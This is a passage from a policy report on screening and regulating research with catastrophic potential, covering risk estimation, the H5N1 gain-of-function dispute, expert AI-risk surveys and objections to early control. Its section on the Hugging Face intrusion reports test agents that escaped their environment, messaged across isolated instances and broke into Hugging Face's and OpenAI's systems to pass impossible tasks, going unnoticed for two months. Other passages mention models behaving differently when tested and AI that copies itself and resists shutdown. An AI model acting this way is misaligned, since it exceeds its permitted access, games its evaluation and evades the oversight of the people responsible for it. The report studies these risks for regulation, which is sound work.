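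The Global Call for AI Red Lines is a good source of further candidates, but they still need screening. Campaigners launched it at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, urging governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross. Their examples include letting AI control nuclear weapons, killing without meaningful human control, developing systems that copy or improve themselves without human authorisation, social scoring, and AI that passes itself off as a person. The last two may deserve a ban, and the AI Act already prohibits some social scoring, but neither has a credible route to mass death.

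### Five screening questions

The five questions below combine the most useful parts of these screens. No authority uses them in this form.

1. Could the harm be catastrophic? Someone should be able to describe the steps from the research to mass death or comparable irreversible harm. OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths or injuries is lower, which suits a company choosing what to test better than a state choosing what to forbid.
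2. Would the harm be irreversible or self-spreading? Every death is irreversible, so the point here is whether people could stop the harm once it had begun and repair most of what it damaged.
3. Does the research supply a missing step? Work that repeats what any textbook contains adds little danger. Work that removes the one obstacle that has held attackers back adds a lot, even if the paper looks modest.
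4. Could others copy the result cheaply? The caution of the first laboratory protects nobody if a careless or hostile group can repeat the work for a few thousand euros.
5. Would a defence be ready in time? A defence that exists on paper does not count if the harm would spread in weeks and the defence takes a year to deploy.

A research area belongs on the shortlist if its harm could be catastrophic, the research supplies a missing step towards that harm, and at least one of these is true: the harm would be hard to stop, the result would be easy to copy, or the defence would come too late. "Possibly" counts as a yes at this stage, because shortlisting leads to a closer review, not a ban.

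| Research area | Catastrophic harm? | Irreversible or self-spreading? | Missing step? | Cheap to copy? | Defence in time? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Possibly, if one group can launch many thousands of drones against people | Drones do not multiply, but two automated forces could escalate faster than commanders react | Yes for software that finds and attacks people without an operator; no for ordinary navigation | Yes for the software; the drones need factories | Doubtful: jamming a radio link fails against a drone that needs none | Short list, for weapons that can attack people in large numbers |
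| Automated AI research | Possibly, through later systems that people cannot control; experts disagree | Yes: nobody can withdraw a discovery, and each system can speed up work on the next | Yes: it replaces scarce expert labour | Yes if the model leaks, since running it takes far fewer chips than training it | Doubtful: safety testing may take longer than the next improvement | Short list |
| AI for biology | Yes: a pandemic can kill millions | Yes: pathogens spread by themselves | Yes for help with designing or making dangerous pathogens; no for most medical work | Yes for the model; laboratory work still takes skill | No: developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best | Short list, for the dangerous part |
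| AI for cyber operations | Possibly, if attacks cut off power, water and hospitals for weeks | Partly: malicious code can spread by itself, but engineers can usually restore systems | Yes for tools that find and exploit unknown flaws unaided | Yes: both the tools and the attacks are software | Partly: defenders can use the same tools, but many utilities and hospitals install repairs slowly | Short list, for attacks on critical infrastructure |
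| Self-replicating machines | Possibly, if they could live off materials found in nature | Yes, by design | Not yet: existing machines depend on parts that people supply | Yes: each machine carries its own instructions | Unknown: nobody has had to build one | Watch list |
| Care robots | No: a fault injures the people nearby | No: owners can switch them off and makers can recall them | No: lifting and fetching give an attacker nothing new | Yes for the software, but the copy is no more dangerous | Yes: force limits and stop buttons already exist | Leave to product law |
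| Self-driving cars | Unlikely: crashes kill a few people at a time, though a bad update could affect a whole fleet | No: operators can halt the fleet | Little: attackers can already use ordinary vehicles | Yes for the software; the cars are expensive | Mostly, unless attackers lock the operator out | Leave to vehicle and cybersecurity law |

The missing-step question narrows the list most, leaving only a small part of the research in biology, weapons and cyber operations that needs attention. Kurzweil recommended a similar approach when he argued against giving up whole fields.

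Cyber operations are the closest call among the areas that pass the screen, because companies and hospitals recover from most attacks. They pass because a capability that was missing now exists. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes the first model the company has placed at its Critical cyber threshold. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This evidence of capability comes from the model's own developer, and it does not show that such an attack would kill on a large scale.

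Self-driving cars do not meet the screen's criteria for catastrophic potential, even though road traffic kills more than a million people a year. Those deaths come from many separate crashes, and investigators can learn from each one and order changes. If a regulator ranked technologies by total deaths, cars would rank above engineered pathogens, which have killed very few people so far.

### Self-replicating machines

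A machine that builds copies of itself could turn a small mistake into a very large one. If each machine made one copy a day, a single machine would become about 1.07 billion (2^30) after 30 days. This kind of growth was one of Joy's worries about robots.

A population of self-replicating machines stops growing when the scarcest part or material runs out. If every copy needs a microchip, the population cannot outgrow the supply of microchips, and very few factories can make advanced ones. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could in principle build a copy of itself from a stock of parts, but supplying those parts has been the obstacle ever since. RepRap, a 3D printer that first copied its own printed parts in 2008, needs a person to buy the motors and electronics and assemble the printer.

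Living material comes closer to self-replication. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), Sam Kriegman and colleagues described clusters of frog cells that swept loose cells into new clusters, which could then do the same. An AI program chose a shape for the clusters that kept the process going for more rounds. The process still depended on the researchers to keep supplying loose cells in a dish.

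Eric Drexler's early writing made runaway replicators famous, but he later played down the danger of an accident. He and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004) that nanotechnology factories would not need free-roaming replicators, so nobody would have a commercial reason to build one. Someone could still try to build one deliberately.

So the area belongs on a watch list, and it would move to the short list if a project set out to make machines that copy themselves from materials found outdoors. The Foresight Institute's proposed rule against making such machines would restrict almost no research today, because hardly anyone wants to do the work.

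An AI model that can copy itself onto other machines, pay for computing power and resist shutdown is a more pressing concern than a robot that builds robots, because software needs only computers, which are everywhere, rather than a stock of parts. The EU Code treats self-replication as one way people could lose control of a model. The table lists it under automated AI research because the same systems are likely to acquire both abilities.

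### Artificial suffering as a test of the definition

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed restricting research to prevent machine suffering rather than human deaths. *Artificial Suffering* (2021) calls for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create conscious machines or "knowingly risks" creating them. Metzinger fears that conscious machines might suffer, and that developers could copy them in enormous numbers before anyone noticed. He would allow ending the moratorium early, or extending or narrowing it, as knowledge improves.

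Richard Posner's definition of catastrophe would exclude machine suffering, as would a definition based on the number of human deaths. The definition of catastrophic potential used here includes irreversible harm on a scale comparable with mass death. Millions of suffering machines could qualify, since switching them off would not undo what they had suffered. That depends on whether machine suffering counts as harm, a question of values that a legislature should settle before a regulator applies the screen. The EU Code gives a limited basis for considering it, since it lists "non-human welfare" among its examples of risks to consider.

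If a parliament decides that it does count, the missing-step question becomes very hard to answer, because scientists disagree about what produces consciousness. According to global workspace theory, a mind is conscious when it broadcasts information widely among its parts, and an engineer might build that into software. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware, so an ordinary computer would have almost none, whatever program it ran. Whether a laboratory would "knowingly risk" creating consciousness may therefore depend on which theory is correct. The neuroscientist Anil Seth suspects that consciousness depends on being alive, which would put nearly all of today's AI research outside Metzinger's moratorium.

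In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas instead argue that organisations should prioritise understanding and detecting consciousness in AI. Organisations should build conscious systems, they argue, only if doing so would contribute significantly to this research and they have effective ways to limit suffering. This approach addresses a weakness of a broad moratorium, which could stop the studies needed to decide when to lift it. But it relies on laboratories to judge their own work, which they have incentives to judge favourably.

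Metzinger's proposal therefore belongs on the watch list. The possible harm is vast, but no one can yet describe a credible route to it or say which experiments would make it possible. A narrower rule against deliberately trying to build a system that suffers would avoid most of these difficulties.

### False positives and false negatives

Even a good screen flags far more harmless projects than dangerous ones, because dangerous projects are rare. Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 projects, of which five are dangerous. The screen catches four of these, misses one, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 995, or about 50 projects. Only about 7 per cent of the flagged projects are dangerous, so automatically banning them all would stop about 12 harmless projects for each dangerous one. These numbers are invented, but any screen for a rare danger has this problem.

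A dangerous project that escapes the screen is harder to deal with, since nobody knows that it exists. Posner may have missed one such risk in 2004, when he set superintelligence aside as decades away, and a one-time screen would have left it there. Company frameworks have the same weakness. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The study scored only what the policies promise, so a company may do more in practice, but outsiders can't rely on that.

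Screens also go out of date. OpenAI said in August 2026 its framework, largely written in December 2023, was obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, and that it was preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

A regulator can reduce both kinds of error by screening in two steps. Researchers would fill out a short questionnaire for every project, and experts would review only the projects it flags, so most harmless work would be delayed by an afternoon rather than a year. To find what the questionnaire misses, the regulator could have the same experts review a small random sample of the cleared projects, let scientists and the public nominate new areas, and repeat the process every year. If the experts find a dangerous project in the sample, the regulator could add a question to flag similar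 ones.

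## Estimating the risk without a record of accidents

The research areas on the short list could plausibly cause mass death, but none has yet done so. An insurer can estimate the risk of car crashes from millions of past claims, but a regulator of automated AI research or AI for biology has to estimate the chance of a first disaster, and every method of doing so can be wrong by a large factor.

### Expected loss

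Risk estimates usually start with expected loss, which is probability multiplied by harm, as in Johnson's calculations. If an event that would kill 10 million people has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is 10,000,000 × 0.0001, or 1,000 deaths a year. This is a long-run average. Almost every year would pass without a death, and the chance of the event within 50 years would be about 0.5 per cent.

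If the true probability is a hundred times higher, at 1 in 100, the expected loss is 100,000 deaths a year. If it is a hundred times lower, at 1 in a million, the expected loss is 10 deaths a year. Estimates for unprecedented events often differ by more than this.

The arithmetic is still useful if the regulator starts with the harm a rule would do and works out how likely the disaster must be to justify it. Suppose a licensing scheme would remove the risk entirely but delay new medicines, causing 200 deaths a year. If the disaster would kill 10 million people, the scheme saves lives on average when the yearly chance of disaster is above 1 in 50,000. The regulator then only has to judge whether the probability is above or below that figure, which is easier than estimating it exactly. Anyone who thinks deaths in a single disaster are worse than the same number of scattered deaths would accept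 the scheme at a lower probability.

### Accident and near-miss records

Small accidents can be common enough to count even when large ones are too rare. US laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs and toxins filed 639 reports of releases between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven of the reports involved an infected worker, and none of those workers died or infected anyone else. A regulator can start with the rate of infections and estimate how often an infection might lead to an outbreak.

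Counting accidents is much less useful when there have been none. Statisticians use a "rule of three": if something has not happened in *n* years, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its yearly rate is below about 3/*n*. Ten years without an AI catastrophe therefore show only that the yearly chance was probably below about 30 per cent. Showing that the chance was below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 years without a catastrophe, and the systems would have to stay the same throughout.

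Near misses provide evidence sooner than accidents do. The break-in at Hugging Face, which involved about 700 AI agents according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), shows that AI agents can escape a test environment. But estimating how often escapes happen requires knowing how many similar tests companies run and how many escapes they missed or kept quiet. A company that monitors its systems closely may also report more near misses than a careless one.

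### Fault trees

Nuclear and aviation engineers often estimate the chance of a rare accident with a fault tree, which starts from the accident and works back to the failures that could cause it. For the robot chemist, the accident might be the release of a nerve agent. Suppose the model has a 1-in-10 chance of proposing the agent in a given year, the safety lock then has a 1-in-100 chance of failing to stop it, and the person on duty has a 1-in-10 chance of missing it. The release requires all three failures, so the engineer multiplies their chances and gets 1 in 10,000 a year. Where any one of several failures would be enough, the engineer adds their chances to get a rough total.

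These figures are invented, and the method's main weakness is that one event can defeat several barriers at once. An intruder who took over the company's network could request the poison, disable the lock and hide the alarm. If the yearly chance of this were 1 in 1,000, it would be ten times as likely as the accident in the original tree. A fault tree also leaves out failures that nobody has thought of. AI makes this problem worse because a capable system, unlike a valve, may search for ways around its barriers. A fault tree is still worth drawing because it shows which barriers safety depends on most.

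### Tests of model capabilities

A capability test can supply the figure for one branch of the tree, such as the chance that a model can design a nerve agent or defeat the lock. It is often the best evidence about a new model because testers can run it before anyone is hurt. But the risk also depends on who has access to the model, whether any of them want to cause harm, and whether they can get the ingredients.

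Success in a test is stronger evidence that a model has a capability than failure is that it lacks one. A model that succeeds has the capability, at least under the test's conditions, but one that fails may have had poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools, and someone may later retrain it. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Tests can also overstate a model's ability, since a model may pass a written virology exam without being able to help a novice with the practical work.

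The risk also depends on the number of attempts. If a model fails all 100 attempts at a dangerous task, its success rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, by the rule of three. If users made a million attempts after release, up to 30,000 could then succeed.

Test results also go out of date. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). That finding does not cover the next model or an existing model with better tools.

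### The chance that the risk argument is wrong

A very low estimate is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed this problem in a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

P(X | A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and it is the only figure a safety report gives. The second half of the formula adds the risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

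Suppose a report calculates a one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe. Reviewers think there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. The chance that the argument is sound and a catastrophe happens anyway is just under one in a billion, while the chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is one in a million. The total risk is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

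Assuming a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Mistakes can be in the theory, the model or the calculation. In 1954, for example, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

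One influential analysis put the risk that the Brookhaven collider would destroy the Earth below two in a billion per year of operation, but the argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated risk. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers noticed a flaw in the argument. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but that evidence is weak because nobody would be here to observe the alternative. Their corrected estimate was still below one in a trillion per year. Because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, the risk depends heavily on P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which is also the hardest number to estimate.

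The same problem affects even smaller figures. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist who had assessed the Large Hadron Collider spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 for a black-hole disaster. The chance of a mistake in the physics is far larger than that.

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't justify banning everything, even though nobody can prove that an act like dropping a pencil is safe. They reason that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to a disaster, so not dropping it is just as likely to cause one. The short list already requires a credible mechanism. Where such a mechanism exists, a regulator gains more from a second, independent safety argument than from making the first more precise, because the case for safety would then fail only if both arguments failed.

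### The dispute over enhanced influenza viruses

The best-documented attempt to quantify the risk of dangerous research concerns H5N1, a bird flu that killed about 60 per cent of people with confirmed infections. Researchers altered it to spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for humans in flu research. Soon after the US government paused new funding for such work, *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimated the chance that an accident would start a pandemic.

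The estimate was based on records from US laboratories, which listed four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, over 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about a 0.2 per cent chance of an infection per laboratory-year. Simple models gave a 5 to 60 per cent chance that one infection would spread widely. If the resulting pandemic reached 24 to 38 per cent of the world's population and killed 1 to 60 per cent of those infected, the expected loss would be between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory did the work.

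Their article also contains a slip of the kind Ord and colleagues warn about. It gives 2 million deaths as the low figure for a pandemic, but if 24 per cent of 7 billion people were infected and 1 per cent of them died, there would be about 17 million deaths. The final figure of 2,000 expected deaths fits 17 million, not 2 million.

Ron Fouchier, who led some of the ferret experiments at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, responded in January 2015 in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. None of the recorded US infections involved a virus, so he started from an infection rate below 1 in 70,000 per person-year. He divided this by 10 for his laboratory's airtight cabinets and trained staff, by about 3 for vaccination and by 5 for antiviral drugs. He also divided the 5 to 60 per cent chance of spread by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus, by another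 100 because the worker would be in quarantine, and by 2 because the virus was adapted to ferrets.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a worker is infected | 0.2% per laboratory-year | At most 1 in 10 million per person-year |
| Chance that the infection then spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Combined chance per year for a laboratory with ten staff | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion |

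The estimates differ by a factor of 30 to 40 million. Fouchier divided by 10 once and by 100 twice, which accounts for a factor of 100,000. Without those divisions, his estimate would be between 1 in 4 million and 1 in 330,000 a year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called the factor of 10 arbitrary and saw no data to support the quarantine figure. They thought treatment would reduce infectiousness by a factor of 5 to 8 at most, and only if someone noticed the infection in time. The historical infection rate already included many vaccinated workers, so Fouchier had partly counted the benefit of vaccination twice. He had also treated zero viral infections as proof of a rate below 1/*n*, when the rule of three puts the upper limit at 3/*n*. His safeguards protected only his own laboratory, but in three recent incidents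 staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had sent dangerous material out of containment because they thought it was harmless.

In *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”* (April 2015), Fouchier accepted that the factor of 10 needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses, and that safety equipment could not stop someone from deliberately removing a virus. He otherwise stood by his estimate.

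Fouchier was right that an average laboratory is a poor guide to one built for this purpose. But his result depends on many safeguards all working, and the chance that he misjudged one of them is much larger than 1 in 33 billion. Both sides also had a position to defend, since Fouchier did this research for a living and Lipsitch and Inglesby had supported the funding pause.

The US National Institutes of Health later hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, for an independent assessment. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) reports that Gryphon put the yearly chance of an accident in this kind of US research causing a pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent. This figure is for the whole country. If several laboratories do the work, it is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate would imply, but it is vastly higher than Fouchier's.

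Small yearly risks also add up. Fourteen laboratories worldwide were doing such work in 2017, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, those laboratories together would have a 1.4 to 13 per cent chance of starting a pandemic within ten years.

### What experts and forecasters estimate for AI

There is no accident record from which to calculate the risk of an AI catastrophe, so most published estimates come from asking people. A structured method reduces the influence of people who are loud or have a stake in the answer. For example, the University of Queensland (2026) worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a Delphi study of AI risks, in which experts answered anonymously over three rounds and the researchers published only group results. But anonymity does not help if the whole group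 shares a mistaken assumption.

The research group AI Impacts conducted the largest recent survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published in leading AI venues, and 1,580 respondents remained after screening, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. About a quarter of respondents gave at least 25 per cent, and nearly half gave less than 10. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median was 5 per cent.

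Only about 10 per cent of those invited to take the survey replied, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. The survey probably also under-represents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less. The wording of the questions also has a large effect on the answers. The median respondent gave machines a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2042, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the median date was 2098.

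Forecasting panels include people chosen for their accuracy on earlier questions, known as superforecasters. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within a five-year period (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and at 10 per cent if it is rapid. For 2030, the figures were 0.08 and 1 per cent. An earlier round in 2025 had 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). A good record on short-term questions is some evidence of judgement, but nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to use it.

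The two medians of 10 per cent measure different things. The researchers' figure has no deadline and includes a permanent loss of power in which nobody dies. The panel's figure applies only if progress is rapid, and it includes a disaster that kills a billion people but leaves the survivors in control. Even survey organisers can confuse such questions. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an earlier report that presented forecasts of the panel's future judgement as ordinary probabilities.

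The choice of respondents can affect a survey's risk estimate more than anything else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe loss of power rose from 50 to 70 per cent by the end of the event.

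Prominent individuals disagree even more. Axios lists the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of the chance of catastrophe as 99.99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, gave 10 to 20 per cent but said that anyone offering such a number is "just making a wild guess". The formula for flawed arguments also applies to very high estimates. If there is a 10 per cent chance that Yampolskiy's argument is flawed, and a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall estimate falls to about 90 per cent.

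Guesses like these can still inform a decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that regulators have no alternative to rough expert probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. The estimates are good evidence that many informed people do not consider the risk negligible. Even the panel's 2 per cent by 2100 is about 1 in 3,700 a year, well above the 1 in 10,000 in the example of expected loss. The gap between the slow and rapid scenarios is also informative, because the same people answered both questions. But the numbers are too imprecise to distinguish a 3 per cent risk from a 6 per cent one, and they don't show which experiment to stop.

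Polls about policy do not measure the probability of catastrophe. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone could hold that view whether they put the probability at 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

### What to record

A regulator should publish the range of estimates and the reasons for it. Averaging the estimates would hide the disagreement: the average of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 400 billion is about 1 in 2,000, so the lower estimate has almost no effect. For the influenza research, the record could look like this:

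| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Event and unit | An accident at one laboratory starts a pandemic; chance per laboratory-year |
| Range | From 1 in 400 billion (Fouchier) to 1 in 1,000 (Lipsitch and Inglesby) |
| Assumptions that matter most | Whether ordinary accident records apply; whether staff notice an infection before it spreads; whether a virus adapted to ferrets spreads well in people |
| Dissent | Fouchier rejects rates from average laboratories; Lipsitch and Inglesby reject his factors of 10 and 100 |
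| What would raise the estimate | Routine testing finds infections that staff had not noticed; more material leaves containment by mistake |
| What would lower it | Separate records for high-containment virus laboratories show many years without an infection; drills show that quarantine works |

The record should also include who made each estimate, their interests and a date for review. An entry for an AI system needs the exact version of the model and the tools testers gave it, because a change to either can make the estimate obsolete.

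## Deciding whether to act before the evidence is conclusive

Published estimates of the risk from enhanced influenza research differ by a factor of millions, and those for AI are mostly informed guesses. A regulator still has to choose between restricting research now and waiting to learn more. Restricting it now may stop useful work because of a danger that turns out not to exist, but if the regulator waits, it may be too late for a restriction to work.

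### Control gets harder as the evidence improves

The technology-policy scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government can change the course of a new technology cheaply but does not yet know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, whole industries depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

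Leaded petrol is a good example. In the 1920s several American workers died while making the lead additive, and the US Surgeon General set up a committee to examine it. The committee found no good grounds for a ban and asked for more studies. By the 1970s, when researchers showed that lead from traffic was harming children's brains, refiners and carmakers across the world had designed their plants and engines around the additive. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

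Collingridge thought forecasts too unreliable to justify banning everything whose effects governments could not foresee. He advised decision-makers to favour choices they could easily correct if they turned out to be wrong. On this view, a regulator should ask whether society could still change course if the research proved dangerous.

Barnett argues that it may soon be too late for governments to restrain AI. He lists 15 developments that would make it harder, and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse, six difficult and four reversible. The almost irreversible ones include the discovery of a more efficient training method and the training of a "catastrophically dangerous" model. The difficult ones include the spread of AI chips to owners nobody has recorded and an economy's dependence on AI. The reversible ones include a government's refusal to accept foreign inspectors and the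 political influence of AI companies.

Barnett sees no clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until it has been trained. He therefore wants governments to take steps now that would not halt any research. Governments would record where AI chips are, require new chips to report their location, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, make developers report capabilities and incidents, and start talks between the United States and China on verification.

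The lack of a clear warning is a reason to act in any year, so a regulator cannot use it to decide how much to spend. One of Barnett's proposals would also make small buyers dependent on a few cloud companies, because it would limit their direct purchases of AI chips and have them rent computing power from large data centres. His argument works best for measures like incident reporting and a register of chips, which would be useful even if he is wrong about how close the danger is.

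### The Hugging Face intrusion

Some harm happens before release, so a regulator who waits for a finished product can miss it. In July 2026, Hugging Face discovered that AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps, had broken into part of its network. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was behind it. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

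The agents had been taking an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) said it had deliberately turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure the most the models could do, and had given them no direct internet access. The agents found a way out and attacked Hugging Face to find a way to pass the test. OpenAI's researchers had accidentally set impossible tasks, about 200 of them according to a security adviser quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged some 70,000 messages and files.

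This had gone on for two months before anyone realised what the agents were doing, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI then invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risk, to investigate. They had six days in its offices, and OpenAI limited their detailed study to the week of the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had also broken into OpenAI's own computers. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought this break-in was probably more important than the Hugging Face attack for judging how serious the incident was.

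A rule that applies only from release would not have covered OpenAI's internal-only prototype. The incident is good evidence for rules on containment, monitoring and incident reporting at the research stage. It is much weaker evidence that AI research will cause a catastrophe, since nobody died and Hugging Face's staff stopped the attack. The intrusion also began in a test meant to measure danger, so a law requiring more such tests without secure containment could cause more escapes.

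OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, agreed in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and gave her personal opinion that it might be the last one. If she is right, a regulator cannot count on a series of small accidents to show when to act.

### Objections to early control

Critics of early control can point to forecasts that were wrong. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It released the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In a related complaint, Joshua New argued in *Response to the European Parliament’s Public Consultation on Civil Law Rules* (2017) that the Parliament had worded its questions on robotics to win support for a policy "based on fear" rather than one that supported innovation. New was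 writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation.

The complaint about leading questions is fair, and a regulator can meet it by publishing the full range of estimates and the dissent. But false alarms may be rarer than critics suppose. For the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms and judged that only four really were false alarms. That count may be too low, because the volume argues for precaution and because a ban can stop the research that would have exposed a false alarm. Still, the finding is a reason to check each claim that a past warning was mistaken.

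Another objection is that an early rule may define the wrong thing. In 2017 EUnited Robotics, which represents European robot makers, complained that the European Parliament's proposals treated self-driving cars, toys, medical devices, industrial robots and software as one category (Heney, 2017, *European Parliament’s motion on robotics regulation may bolster bureaucracy*). Similarly, the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after such models became widely used. The best reply is for the law to define the danger as a capability, let a regulator set and change the technical thresholds, and lapse on a set date.

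People who oppose a rule because the danger is remote are also relying on a forecast. EUnited Robotics, for example, did not expect any robot on the market in the next 10 to 15 years to be so autonomous that nobody could be held accountable for it. Only nine years later, The Record expected the Hugging Face intrusion to raise questions about liability, although that case involved software rather than robots.

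Early control could also lead to deaths by delaying useful work. A United Nations panel of 40 experts, whose first report appeared in July 2026, credits AI with earlier detection of breast cancer and faster vaccine development, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, also warned that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. We can infer little from that about how likely such harm is, so the lack of a guarantee would not justify stopping medical AI in general. A targeted rule would not affect most of that work, and the regulator should count any delays it does cause among the rule's harms.

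Rules can also protect companies that are already ahead. EUnited Robotics warned that compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and registration would impose "huge costs" on small firms, which cannot spread the expense over many sales. A regulator can exempt small developers by setting a threshold for computing power, as the AI Act does. But a European company would then face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor to the leaders. Public testing facilities would lower that cost without weakening the rule.

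The hardest objection for the EU to answer is that restricted research would move abroad. The UN panel cites estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent. If the EU alone restricted the training of frontier models, most of the work would continue elsewhere, perhaps by less careful developers. EU ministers called for a global agreement on AI safety on 1 December 2026, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, and the British prime minister also wants one, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Until such an agreement exists, a regulator should judge each rule by what it would achieve without one. For example, a rule on unattended nerve-agent chemistry in European laboratories would still protect people living nearby.

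### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the strategy of limiting who has access to dangerous AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will spread through the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly, and that people will have time to adapt. They think restrictions on who may build powerful models are hard to enforce and fragile, because a single leak can defeat a policy that relies on nobody else having a dangerous model. Restrictions would also concentrate power in the few companies allowed to do the work, which would leave society worse off if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

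Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. They favour incident reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger defences where attacks arrive. For example, a model often cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, but an email filter can check the sender and the links.

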